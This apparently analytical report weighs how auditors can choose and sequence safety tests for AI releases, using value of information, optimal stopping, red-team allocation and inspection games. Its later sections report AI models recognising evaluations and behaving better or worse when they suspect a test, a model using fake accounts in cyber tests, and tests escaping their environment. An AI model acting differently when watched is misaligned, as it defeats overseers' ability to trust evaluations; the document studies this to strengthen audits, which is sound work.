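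The auditor must also decide what information to treat as already known. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines a signal's value as what it adds for an ideal decision-maker who already has other information. Similarly, in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an AI assistant's accuracy alone matters less than what a person can achieve by combining its advice with their own knowledge. In an audit, the existing information may include the developer's own test results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that sharing such results helps outside evaluators interpret their own findings, but also increases security risks and the developer's workload.

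Those burdens should be counted against a test in the same unit as the payoffs. Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest asking how much the decision-maker would pay to avoid each inconvenience. The unit does not have to be money. In their example, a clinic director measures both the benefit of a new drug and the burden of testing it by the number of patients cured. For an AI audit, a week's delay could count as a week of lost revenue.

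The auditor can then calculate the net gain of each set of tests. If each test costs 2, A alone has a net gain of 2.1, while A and B together have a net gain of 2.49 if their errors are independent and 1.70 if they overlap. More tests make the calculation harder because k pass-or-fail tests can give 2ᵏ combinations of results, and the auditor needs the probability of each combination for both safe and dangerous models. Five tests require 62 probabilities, and twenty require about 2.1 million. Raiffa and Schlaifer would start with an informal shortlist. They think formal methods are useful only for comparing options that already look reasonable, and that nobody should expect to find the best of all possible plans.

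The last step is to vary the inputs and see which ones change the choice. Better information about an uncertain input is worth paying for if it could change the choice. Suppose the auditor owns A and thinks B's errors are equally likely to be independent of A's or to overlap as in the earlier table. On average B would add 1.99, just under its price of 2, so the auditor would not buy it. A study that showed which case was true would let the auditor buy B only when it adds 2.39. The study would be worth about $195,000 for one release, or nearly $2 million if the same choice came up for ten.

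### Published applications

No published study appears to have calculated the value of information for a set of safety tests before an AI release, but developers already make less formal comparisons. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, evaluations differ greatly in the resources they need and the strength of the evidence they provide, and developers choose their methods partly on that basis.

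*CruxBench* (2026) uses the value of information to evaluate the questions language models ask, rather than to choose safety tests. The models receive a long-range forecasting question and propose intermediate questions whose answers should come sooner and shift the forecast. The benchmark scores these proposals using the forecasts on a prediction platform before and after each answer. An auditor could similarly estimate how far a test result would move expert forecasts of harm, but even a large shift would not help the auditor if it left the release decision unchanged.

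*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the release decision as a game involving software vulnerabilities. A panel of language models estimates AI capabilities from benchmark evidence. Each developer's costs of delay and defence are private, so the paper varies them over a range to show where the release decision is a close call. The same approach would suit the last planning step, but the game covers when to release a model rather than which tests to buy.

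UK AISI's tool optstop saves money by ending an evaluation once its estimate of a model's performance is precise enough. But a more precise estimate may not improve the release decision. If a model is almost certainly far below a danger threshold, a rough estimate may be enough, while a close case could justify a much more precise one.

Medical researchers have come closer to what an auditor needs by using value of information analysis to decide whether a risk prediction model needs more data before doctors rely on it. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022) compares treating nobody, treating everybody and treating only those the model rates as high-risk. The value of perfect information is the average benefit of always choosing the best of these three options, minus the average benefit of choosing the one that looks best on current data.

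The benefit is the number of true positives minus a penalty for false positives. The penalty depends on the risk threshold at which treatment becomes worthwhile. A threshold of 2% implies that one true positive is worth 49 false positives. Similarly, the 1/21 threshold in the release example implies that one dangerous release is as bad as 20 safe releases are good.

*Uncertainty and Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (2021) applied value-of-information analysis to a model predicting deaths after heart attacks. With data on 1,000 patients and a 2% risk threshold, perfect predictions would have added 0.0005 in net benefit per patient, or five more true positives per 10,000 patients. In *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024), a further study of 1,000 patients was expected to add 0.00101 in net benefit per decision. Across the whole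 population, that equals 806 more true positives or 39,500 fewer false positives.

These gains are tiny for each patient but add up over hundreds of thousands of decisions. A developer makes only a few major release decisions a year, so a test's benefits have to cover its cost over far fewer decisions, each with much larger stakes. The medical researchers could also use patient records to estimate how wrong their models might be, while an AI auditor would have to rely mainly on expert judgement.

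### Are the inputs just guesses?

Nobody could measure the 10% chance of danger or the $200 million loss in the release example, and a precise-looking answer could give false authority to whoever chose the numbers. Raiffa and Schlaifer reply that decisions made without such numbers are "essentially arbitrary", because people still act on probabilities and preferences without stating them. A developer who accepted the other numbers in the example and released the model because A cleared it would be acting as if the loss were below $405 million, a figure that other people could dispute once they knew it.

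This is a good argument for stating the inputs, but it does not make them accurate. A stronger reply is that the auditor often doesn't need exact numbers to reject a purchase:

- Whatever the probability of danger and the size of the loss, perfect information cannot be worth more than the gain from releasing a safe model. In the example, any set of tests that costs more than 10 is too expensive for this decision alone.
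- Once the auditor has A's result and B's, and their errors are independent, perfect information would add only 2.51. A red-teaming exercise costing 3 would not be worth buying, however accurate it was.
- If B misses at least half of the dangerous models that A misses, it adds no more than 2, however few false alarms it gives.

Ranges can also rule out a test when several inputs are uncertain. Suppose experts put the chance of danger between 10% and 30% and the loss between 500 and 2,000, and agree that a test would miss at least 20% of dangerous models and clear at most 95% of safe ones. Even with a 10% chance of danger and a loss of 500, the values most favourable to release, a clear result justifies release only if the share of dangerous models missed divided by the share of safe models cleared is below 0.18. The lowest possible ratio is 0.21, so the test has no value by itself anywhere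 in these ranges, even if it is free. It could still be useful with another test, so the auditor should check sets of tests before discarding it.

But a range does not always show whether a test is worth its price. If the chance of danger in the original example could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, an independent B would add between 0.75 and 4.0 to the value of A. If B's price were 2, which falls between those values, the auditor would have to narrow the range for the chance of danger or make a judgement.

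The calculation also depends on attitudes to risk. The example treats a loss of 200 as 20 times as important as a gain of 10, which may be wrong if the loss would bankrupt the company. For people who are not neutral about risk, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the increase in their expected utility from the most they should be willing to pay for the information. It advises against using the first measure to compare information across decisions when risk attitude matters.

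Some people may not be willing to state a single probability. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) show that when probabilities are ambiguous, information can have a negative value, depending on the decision-maker's attitude to ambiguity. Suppose an auditor is confident that a model has a 4% chance of being dangerous, and releasing it has an expected payoff of 1.6. A new test passes half of all models, but nobody knows whether passing is a good or bad sign, so after either result the chance of danger could be anywhere from 0 to 8%. An auditor who always prepares for the worst would then hold the model back whatever the result, and lose the 1.6. An auditor who used a single probability could ignore the test, so its value to them would be at least zero.

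More seriously, the calculation, like a risk model built on expert judgement, covers only the dangers that somebody has thought of. A commenter on *Value of Information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that these methods usually assume a complete and unbiased model of the problem, and that people are bad at predicting the results of research before they have done any. The calculation would undervalue open-ended red-teaming most, because one of the main purposes of red-teaming is to find failures that nobody has listed, and the calculation assigns no value to finding them. Varying the inputs would not reveal the omission, because a missing danger has no input to vary. An auditor could reserve part of the budget for exploratory tests, but would have to use judgement to decide how much.

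## Should tests be chosen in advance or one at a time?

An auditor who commits to a full set of tests in advance will sometimes pay for a result that can't change the decision. In the release example, the developer should hold back any model that test A flags, whatever the result of test B. An auditor who runs A first can skip B when A flags the model.

Suppose test A costs $0.5 million, test B costs $2 million, and their errors are independent. Running both on every model costs $2.5 million. Since 83% of models pass A, running B only on those models costs $2.16 million on average (0.5 + 0.83 × 2). The developer still makes the same decisions, so the tests are still worth $6.49 million, and their net value rises from $3.99 million to $4.33 million. Starting with B would cost about $2.42 million on average, because the auditor would pay for the more expensive test every time.

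Choosing tests one at a time can also make a test worth buying. Test B adds 2.39, so an auditor who runs it on every model should pay no more than that. An auditor who runs it only on models that test A clears can pay up to 2.88.

When to run B depends on the initial chance of danger. If it is 1% instead of 10%, the developer should release any model that A clears, even if B flags it. B is then useful only after A flags a model, because the developer should still release that model if B clears it.

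| Chance of danger | When to run B | Net value, A alone | Net value, both every time | Net value, B only when useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | After A clears the model | 3.60 | 3.99 | 4.33 |
| 1% | After A flags the model | 0.11 | −1.32 | 0.47 |

At 1%, an auditor with a fixed plan would leave B out. UK AISI uses full red-teaming only after a quicker round gives a worrying result. This resembles the sequential plan in the second row, which suits models that are probably safe.

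### Weitzman's rule

The classic theory of sequential search comes from economics. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagined Pandora facing several closed boxes. Each box contains a prize of unknown size and has a known opening fee. Pandora can stop at any time and keep the best prize she has found.

Weitzman gives each box a reservation price z, the certain prize that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box. If opening a box takes no time, z satisfies

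c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

where c is the fee and x is the prize. Pandora should open the box with the highest z first, and stop once she has a prize larger than the z of every box still closed. No other strategy does better on average.

The best box to open first may not be the one with the highest expected prize. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two new production processes but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, and otherwise saves nothing. Without the interest charges in the original, alpha's reservation price is 70 and omega's is 140. Starting with omega is worth 78 on average and starting with alpha is worth 75, although alpha is cheaper and has a much higher expected saving. Omega is the better start because, if it succeeds, the company can stop without developing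 alpha.

If every success is worth the same, the rule is to search first where the chance of success per dollar is highest. This rule could suit an auditor who needs to find only one failure serious enough to block a release. Suppose one exercise costs 1 and has a 10% chance of finding such a failure, while another costs 6 and has a 30% chance. Starting with the cheaper exercise costs 6.4 on average, compared with 6.7 for starting with the other.

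Weitzman also notes that the same mathematics can cover the risk that opening a box causes an accident and ends the search. In a related problem, a mining machine may break down at each mine, and the owner should start with the mine that has the most gold per unit of breakdown risk. Similarly, cyber tests might escape their environment and halt the whole programme, as happened at Anthropic in July, so an auditor has a reason to leave the riskiest tests until late.

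Audits break several of the rule's assumptions, most importantly that the boxes' contents are independent. If one red team finds nothing, a similar team is less likely to find anything. *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2021) explains that the best next box can then depend on what was in all the earlier ones. Gergatsouli and Tzamos (2023) prove in *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* that a version of the rule still comes within a fixed factor of the optimum in a related problem, that of minimising the sum of the opening fees and the value chosen. The searcher can learn the correlations from a number of samples that grows polynomially with the number of boxes, but that could still be far more than the few dozen past models an auditor has.

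Pandora also keeps only her best prize, whereas a release decision depends on all the test results. She must open a box before taking it, but a developer can release a model without testing it. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) shows that the problem is NP-hard without this requirement, so it probably has no efficient exact solution. The better of two simple policies, following Weitzman's rule or taking the most promising box unopened, still achieves at least half of the best possible payoff.

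### Diminishing returns after each result

*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) extended the theory of greedy selection to choices made one at a time. After each result, the auditor recalculates the expected gain from every remaining test and runs the one with the highest gain per dollar. The problem is adaptive submodular if no test's expected gain rises as results come in. If, in addition, no test is expected to reduce the value already obtained, the greedy method achieves at least 63% of the value of the best adaptive plan.

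Choosing tests one at a time can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose an auditor has 15 tasks in order of difficulty, and a model can do every task up to some level and none above it. If the auditor chooses the tests in advance, they need all 15 to be sure of finding that level. If they start with the middle task and use each result to halve the remaining range, they need only four.

The release example is not adaptive submodular, however. With a 1% chance of danger, B is worth 0.61 before any testing but 5.34 after A flags the model. The main reason for testing in stages is that a worrying result makes a follow-up test more valuable. Adaptive submodularity rules out this increase in value. Golovin and Krause prove that without adaptive submodularity, some problems are extremely hard even to approximate.

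Their guarantee also requires the auditor to know the probability of every combination of results. It weakens gradually if those probabilities are wrong. If the errors lead the auditor to choose tests with only half the best available gain, the guarantee falls from 63% to 39%. It also assumes that choosing a test does not change the results of the others, which would be false if the developer retrained the model between tests.

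With few tests, an auditor can avoid the approximation by working backwards from the final decision. Each pass-or-fail test is either not yet run, passed or failed, so ten tests have 59,049 possible situations. A computer can easily find the best next step in each of those, but twenty tests have about 3.5 billion. Whatever the number of tests, the auditor still has to estimate the probabilities.

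### Buying measurements case by case

Machine-learning researchers study a similar problem called active feature acquisition. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani, 2025) describes the aim as acquiring measurements one at a time for each case, balancing accuracy against cost. This differs from active learning, in which researchers acquire labels while training a classifier. *Distribution Guided Active Feature Acquisition* (2024) explains that active feature acquisition happens later, when the classifier has to judge a particular case with some of its measurements missing.

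RAND's staff recorded the same indicators for every pneumonia patient. With active feature acquisition, they might have started with blood pressure and the coma score, and measured more only if the patient's risk was still unclear. Valancius, Lennon and Oliva (2023) also use a patient as their example in *Acquisition Conditioned Oracle for Nongreedy Active Feature Acquisition*, and they count the time and risk of each measurement as well as the money. They criticise greedy methods because these overlook measurements that are informative only in combination, like the suppressor in the four-test example.

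Aronsson and colleagues describe four families of methods. Some build the price of each measurement into a decision tree, some plan with a learned statistical model, some use simulated cases to learn which measurements to buy, and some combine planning with learning. All of them need past cases to learn how the measurements relate, so an auditor with only thirty past models would probably do better with a short decision tree that experts can check.

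### When to stop repeating a test

An auditor can also make sequential choices within a single test. UK AISI's optstop, which Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes in detail, uses two stopping rules:

- **Precision:** stop when the 97% credible interval for the score, the range that contains the true value with 97% probability according to the statistical model, is narrower than a chosen width. The default example is five percentage points.
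- **Stabilisation:** stop when the interval has almost ceased to shrink, even if it is still wide.

The statistical model is hierarchical, meaning that it estimates each task's success rate and the spread of rates across tasks at the same time. For pass-or-fail scores, it assumes that

log-odds of success on task i = μ + σzᵢ

where μ is the average level, σ is the spread between tasks, and zᵢ comes from a standard normal distribution. A task with few runs gets an estimate close to the average, while one with many runs depends mainly on its own results. Optstop can therefore stop some tasks earlier than others and still estimate the overall score. Unlike the methods for shortening benchmarks, it does not need past data on each question's difficulty.

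Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 2,000 planned runs, with 200 tasks repeated ten times. He completed all the runs and recorded where optstop would have stopped. It would have skipped between 57% and 97% of them. The share was 59% to 84% for pass-or-fail scores, which are common in safety testing, and at least 93% for continuous scores, because each one carries more information.

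The shortened runs gave nearly the same scores. The average difference was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest was 0.022. Across all nine settings, the estimated bias from stopping early was 0.0003, with a 97% interval from −0.002 to 0.003. When each setting was analyzed separately, three had too little data to show that any bias was negligible.

In a separate simulation with pass-or-fail scores, intervals meant to contain the true success rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. An auditor could therefore stop testing because the interval is narrow, even though it doesn't contain the true rate.

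The savings also depend on how many runs the auditor had planned. With five repeats of 100 tasks and the same target precision, optstop saved 52% and 46% on two pass-or-fail benchmarks. All the trials used public benchmarks, such as mathematics problems and writing tasks, with models no longer at the frontier. The trials are weaker evidence about long agent tasks, where an auditor may plan only a few runs. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that cutting even a few runs can save a lot when each is expensive. It suggests trying the tool on completed evaluations first, then letting it make recommendations during full runs, and only then allowing it to stop them.

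Stopping early is most dangerous when a model rarely succeeds, because the auditor may need to know about even a single success at a harmful task. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before applying the precision rule, and makes the stabilisation rule five times stricter. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, so Pilditch tested it on simulated data with an actual success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 runs and estimated a rate of 2.7%, compared with 910 runs and an estimate of 0.8% with it.

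In that simulation, however, the safeguard applied below 10%, not the default 1%. An early estimate of 2.7% is above the default limit, so the safeguard might not have activated in time under that setting. The safeguard also applies only to low scores. If a benchmark awards a point for each safe answer, a model that behaves dangerously once in 1,000 attempts will score 99.9% and receive no extra testing. An auditor looking for rare harm should reverse the scoring so that harmful behaviour counts as a success.

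### Moving effort towards weaknesses

Red teams face a different choice because they are looking for failures rather than measuring an average. Several recent systems use Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s for choosing between options with unknown success rates. For each scenario, the software keeps a probability distribution over the model's failure rate. Before each run, it draws a random failure rate from every distribution and picks the scenario with the highest draw. It usually picks scenarios where the model has failed often, but it sometimes draws a high rate for an uncertain scenario and runs that one again.

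Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, multiplied each draw by a score from 1 to 5 for how serious a failure would be. They tested the method on 824 recorded runs of an airline customer-service agent in 70 scenarios. Weighted by seriousness, the method found 86% of the failures that a perfectly informed auditor could have found with 50 runs, while spreading the runs evenly found 25%. The advantage shrank as the budget grew, and with 700 runs the figures were 99.7% and 81%.

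A simpler rule did nearly as well on 50 runs, finding 82%. It usually picked the scenario with the highest product of seriousness and past failure rate, and occasionally picked one at random. An auditor could get most of the benefit without the more complicated statistics. Both rules treat scenarios as unrelated, so a failure in one doesn't raise the estimate for similar ones, unless the main method uses a regression on the scenarios' features.

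These figures count every failed run, so rerunning a scenario known to fail keeps raising the total. The tenth failure of the same kind is worth much less to an auditor than the first. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures does not mean finding more varied ones. They also warn against treating a scenario as safe because it received few runs.

*CART* (2026) moves red-team effort among 12 areas of risk in a similar way. In one exercise of 99 rounds, an initial survey of 12 rounds found nothing. The thirteenth round found a weakness, and 58 of the remaining 87 rounds went to the two weakest areas. The other ten areas shared 29 rounds, or about three each. This is a sensible way to learn how serious a known weakness is, but it leaves little evidence about most areas. An auditor could set a minimum number of attempts for each area and let the software allocate the rest.

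### More tests or more compute per test

An auditor can spend extra money on more tests or on letting the model work longer at each one. UK AISI's research suggests that evaluators have often allowed too little time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this limit in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete a simulated attack that takes an expert about 20 hours.

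With 100 million tokens, an auditor could therefore run 40 tasks at the lower limit or two at the higher one. The 40 short runs would give a more precise average, but that average would measure the wrong thing if the auditor wants to know the most a model can do. More short runs would not reveal the error, because each would also stop too soon.

Longer runs help much more on some tests than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised token limits well above the usual levels on several benchmarks. Success rose by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) and on Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions), but by only 0.3 points on a health benchmark and on one of the two software benchmarks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar contrast in cybersecurity. Agents attacking systems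 in Cybench did better with more money, but on a benchmark of defensive investigations, agents often spent the extra money after missing the evidence they needed.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. Using ten runs raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. The three newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. The FrontierMath comparison used only 12 problems, but the benefit of splitting the budget tended to be smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks in the comparison.

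To avoid paying for long runs on every test, the auditor can first run a few tasks from each with increasing limits and see whether success is still rising. If it has levelled off, the money is better spent on another test. If it is still rising, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Early stopping can free tokens for the longer runs: saving 59% of 2,000 runs at 2.5 million tokens each would free enough for 59 runs at 50 million.

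### What adaptive testing costs

Choosing tests based on earlier results can bias the estimates. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs, and an auditor keeps testing until the first failure, then reports one divided by the number of runs as the failure rate. An auditor who sees a failure on the first run would report 100%, and the average report across many such auditors would be about 26%.

Pilditch relies on the Bayesian principle that the posterior does not depend on why data collection stopped. The principle protects an auditor who reports the posterior from a sound model with a prior fixed in advance, but it doesn't correct the raw percentage. Stopping when an estimate is precise is also less harmful than stopping when the result looks interesting.

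Steering tests towards weaknesses also distorts the raw failure percentage. In Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's 50-run comparison, the reported costs and failures per dollar imply that the same agent failed about 44 runs with adaptive testing and about 22 with even testing. An auditor who wants to estimate a failure rate as well as find failures should set aside some runs for randomly sampled scenarios.

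Testing in sequence also takes longer. If A takes a week, waiting for its result means that every model that passes both tests is released a week later. In the original release example, 73% of models pass both and the sequential plan saves $340,000 on average, so the saving disappears if a week's delay costs more than about $460,000. Weitzman left deadlines and parallel searches out of his model for simplicity, but an auditor with two weeks of access has to consider them. Running all the cheap tests at once and using their results to choose the expensive ones would keep much of the benefit of testing in sequence, with only one wait.

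Finally, adaptive testing makes models harder to compare. If auditors gave one model mostly cyber tests and another mostly biology tests, a difference in failure rates could come from the tests rather than the models. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models with the same protocol and the same range of token limits, since newer models often gain more from long runs. Auditors could give every model the same core tests and choose only the rest adaptively.

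A common core would also preserve the data needed to choose tests in future. If auditors run B only on models that A clears, they will have no data on how B performs on the models that A flags, so they will not be able to tell whether B alone would have been enough.

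## What if developers or models adapt to the tests chosen?

Every method so far assumes that a predictor will keep the meaning it had in the data used to choose it. This assumption can fail once money or reputation depends on the predictor, because the people who supply it then have a reason to change it. Some of the best-measured examples come from hospitals.

### Patients who became sicker on paper

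Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals a price for each admission that depends on the diagnosis. A reform in 1988 caused large price changes for 43% of Medicare admissions. Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, found that hospitals responded mainly by moving patients into the diagnosis codes whose prices had risen most, a practice known as upcoding. For-profit hospitals did this more than others. There was little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with the diagnoses that now paid better, or treated those patients more intensively.

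Insurers have done something similar. Private companies that run Medicare plans receive more money for enrollees with higher risk scores, which depend on recorded diagnoses. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimated that enrollees' scores were 6% to 16% higher than they would have been in traditional Medicare, where diagnoses do not affect most payments. An earlier version of the work put the extra public cost at more than $2 billion a year, according to UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015). Scores were highest in plans whose insurers were most closely integrated with doctors.

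A sickness scale that forecasts death has the same weakness as those scores, which forecast spending. An average American hospital in the RAND data had about 72 pneumonia patients a year, of whom 11 or 12 would be expected to die. In the earlier regression example, a coma on arrival raised the predicted chance of death from 5% to 18%. If the hospital wrongly recorded eight such patients a year as comatose, it would add about one expected death, so one more patient could die each year without the hospital looking any worse. RAND's researchers took their indicators from charts that hospitals had written before anyone used the scale to judge them, so the accuracy they measured might not have lasted once the scale was used that way.

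If everyone inflates their scores equally, a regulator can easily correct for it by moving the cutoff. Uneven inflation is more harmful because it adds variation unrelated to the outcome. If the added variation is v times the predictor's original variance, R-squared falls from R² to R²/(1 + v). A predictor that explains 36% of the outcome would explain only 18% when v is 1. At the earlier exchange rate of $100 per unit of squared error, its value would fall from $36 to $18 per case, so a regulator who paid $25 for it based on old data would be overpaying.

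Michael Geruso advised regulators to give less weight to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate. In variable selection, this would mean estimating v for each candidate variable and comparing the reduced R-squared values. R-squared would probably fall less for laboratory results such as blood urea nitrogen than for a yes-or-no note that the patient was confused, although the note takes only half a minute to collect. Cost-aware selection may therefore favor some variables that are quick to collect but predict well only while nobody has a reason to manipulate them.

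### Training towards a benchmark

A benchmark becomes less reliable if its questions, or close variants of them, end up in a model's training data. Suppose a model could answer 60% of the questions without memorisation, but has memorised the answers to a quarter of the whole set, spread evenly over easy and hard questions. It will score 70%, the same as a more capable model that has memorised nothing.

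Researchers can measure such effects by leaking test questions on purpose. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) included some questions from MMLU or TruthfulQA in the training data, one, three or five times each, and compared the resulting models with others trained without the leak. An auditor of a commercial model has no such comparison and usually cannot inspect the training data. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that no single detection method covers every kind of contamination. Methods that are good at finding exact copies do worse on paraphrases, and a clean result doesn't rule out contamination in later training. The survey recommends reporting "no contamination detected" as a result that depends on the method and the auditor's access, and recording the time between the benchmark's release and the model's training data cutoff.

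The direction of the error depends on the test. Memorised answers make a model look more capable, so they would exaggerate the danger on a test of dangerous knowledge. On a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, training on the same requests would make the model look safer than it is.

Training towards a test can be legitimate, though. A developer who sees a model fail a safety test ought to fix the problem, and the next score should then improve. Dafny could distinguish better care from better coding by looking at what hospitals did for patients. An auditor can make a similar check by testing the same behaviour with questions the developer has never seen. If the score rises on the old questions but not on the new ones, the developer has mostly improved the score rather than the model's behaviour.

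### Models that recognise a test

AI models can behave differently in a test, and recent ones are good at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 records, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. On the C-statistic, where 0.5 is guessing, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors. These figures measure what models can do when asked, so they don't show that models consider the question unprompted.

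Williams and colleagues measured both at OpenAI, using GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when a second copy of the model was asked | 98.9% to 100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoned about the oversight process (alignment tests only) | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |
| Stated in its reasoning that it was being tested (alignment tests only) | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |

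The giveaways were often simple, such as exam-style questions. When the researchers instead simulated deployment by having the model continue real conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. This is a strong argument for using such simulations, in addition to their accuracy as forecasts.

Models' unprompted mentions of being tested are a poor guide to how often they recognise tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports UK AISI's comparison of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 identified them 45.5% of the time, but the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An auditor who counted only these mentions would have thought that recognition had fallen by almost 80%, when it had more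 than tripled.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap in six open models. Probes of each model's internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones, with a C-statistic above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign that it recognized a test, and the probe's score for a prompt was nearly unrelated to whether the model mentioned one.

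It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, which suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on suspecting a test. Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. Abdelnabi and Salem note in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it sees no real consequences.

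In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a specific choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company did not report whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The effect of test awareness is also uncertain in the UK AISI cyber tests in which Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement.

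Sometimes a model mentions being tested so often that the results are unusable, even though the money for the test has been spent. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment for this reason. Willison (2025) quotes a passage in which Anthropic gives the same reason for not reporting full results from one set of scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5.

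### What recognition costs an auditor

In the invented release decision, test A misses 20 of every 100 dangerous models. Suppose a share q of dangerous models recognise the test and behave well during it. A would then miss 20 + 80q of every 100, and its value in millions of dollars would fall from 4.1 to

4.1 − 16q

If q is 10%, A is worth $2.5 million. If q is above about 26%, A is worth nothing, because even a model that passes is too likely to be dangerous.

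Adding more tests doesn't solve the problem if the same models recognise them all. With q at 10%, a set of tests that made no other mistakes would be worth at most $7 million, compared with $9 million for perfect information. An auditor should instead be willing to pay extra for realism. Making A realistic enough to cut q from 20% to 5% would raise its value from $0.9 million to $3.3 million. Nobody has a good estimate of q for frontier models, so an auditor would have to try a range of values, as with the other uncertain inputs.

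### Checking at random

If a developer knows which areas an auditor will check, it can put less effort into the others. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which an inspector who can't check everything faces someone who can choose which requirements to neglect.

Suppose an auditor has the budget to check only one of two areas, and a developer will neglect one of them. Undetected neglect causes a harm of 3 in the first area and 1 in the second. If the auditor always checks the first area, the developer can neglect the second undetected, which leaves a harm of 1. If the auditor instead picks at random, checking the first area with probability ¾ and the second with probability ¼, neglecting the first leaves an expected harm of 3 × ¼ = 0.75, and neglecting the second leaves 1 × ¾ = 0.75. The expected harm is the same either way, so the auditor doesn't need to guess which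 area the developer will neglect.

This result assumes that a check always finds neglect, that the developer then fixes it, and that the developer knows how likely each check is but not which checks will be drawn. The next table shows the greatest expected harm when one assumption changes.

| Situation | Always check the first area | Check it three times in four |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 1 | 0.75 |
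| The developer learns the draw before choosing | 1 | 1.5 |
| The developer neglects both areas | 1 | 1.5 |
| A check finds neglect only 80% of the time | 1 | 1.2 |

In the last row, the auditor could reduce the harm to 0.9 by checking the first area seven times in eight. If checks find neglect no more than two-thirds of the time, randomising doesn't help. If the draw leaks, the outcome is worse than under a fixed plan, so an auditor who can't keep the choice secret until the developer has finished its safety work shouldn't randomise in this way.

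Penalties would make random checks more effective. The second area has a one in four chance of being checked, so a developer that cares only about money will not neglect it if the penalty for being caught is more than four times what neglect would save. With a large enough penalty, the developer would not neglect either area.

Randomising makes models harder to compare. If the auditor draws separately for each model, two successive models will both have results in the first area 56% of the time and in the second only 6% of the time. Some draws will also produce a less accurate set of tests, but the loss can be small if several sets are nearly as good as the best. In the earlier four-test example with a budget of 110, the best set, A and D, explained 56% of the variation, while B and C explained 52%. Choosing between them with a coin toss would give 54% on average, and the developer could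 not be sure that any particular test would be used.

With random selection, the auditor occasionally runs tests that a fixed rule would always reject, which helps with choosing future tests. The auditor can instead test every area each time but draw the questions at random from a large private pool, which keeps results more comparable than selecting the tests at random. Drawing questions at random does little about models that recognise the format of a test.

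### Areas tested whatever the calculation says

An auditor could set a minimum for every area of the audit, like the one suggested earlier for red-teaming, and use cost-aware selection only for the rest of the budget. The main reason is that a wrong assumption may cause the calculation to leave out an area, and there would then be no results to reveal the mistake. An area that is never tested is also the obvious one for a developer to neglect.

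Suppose C is the only one of the four tests that covers biology, so the rule requires the auditor to include it. With a budget of 110, the best permitted set explains 52% instead of 56%. At budgets of 90, 140 and 190, the rule changes nothing because the best set already contains C. At 50, the auditor can afford only C, which explains 16% instead of the 36% possible without the rule. A minimum that is sensible for a well-funded audit could use up most of a small audit's budget.

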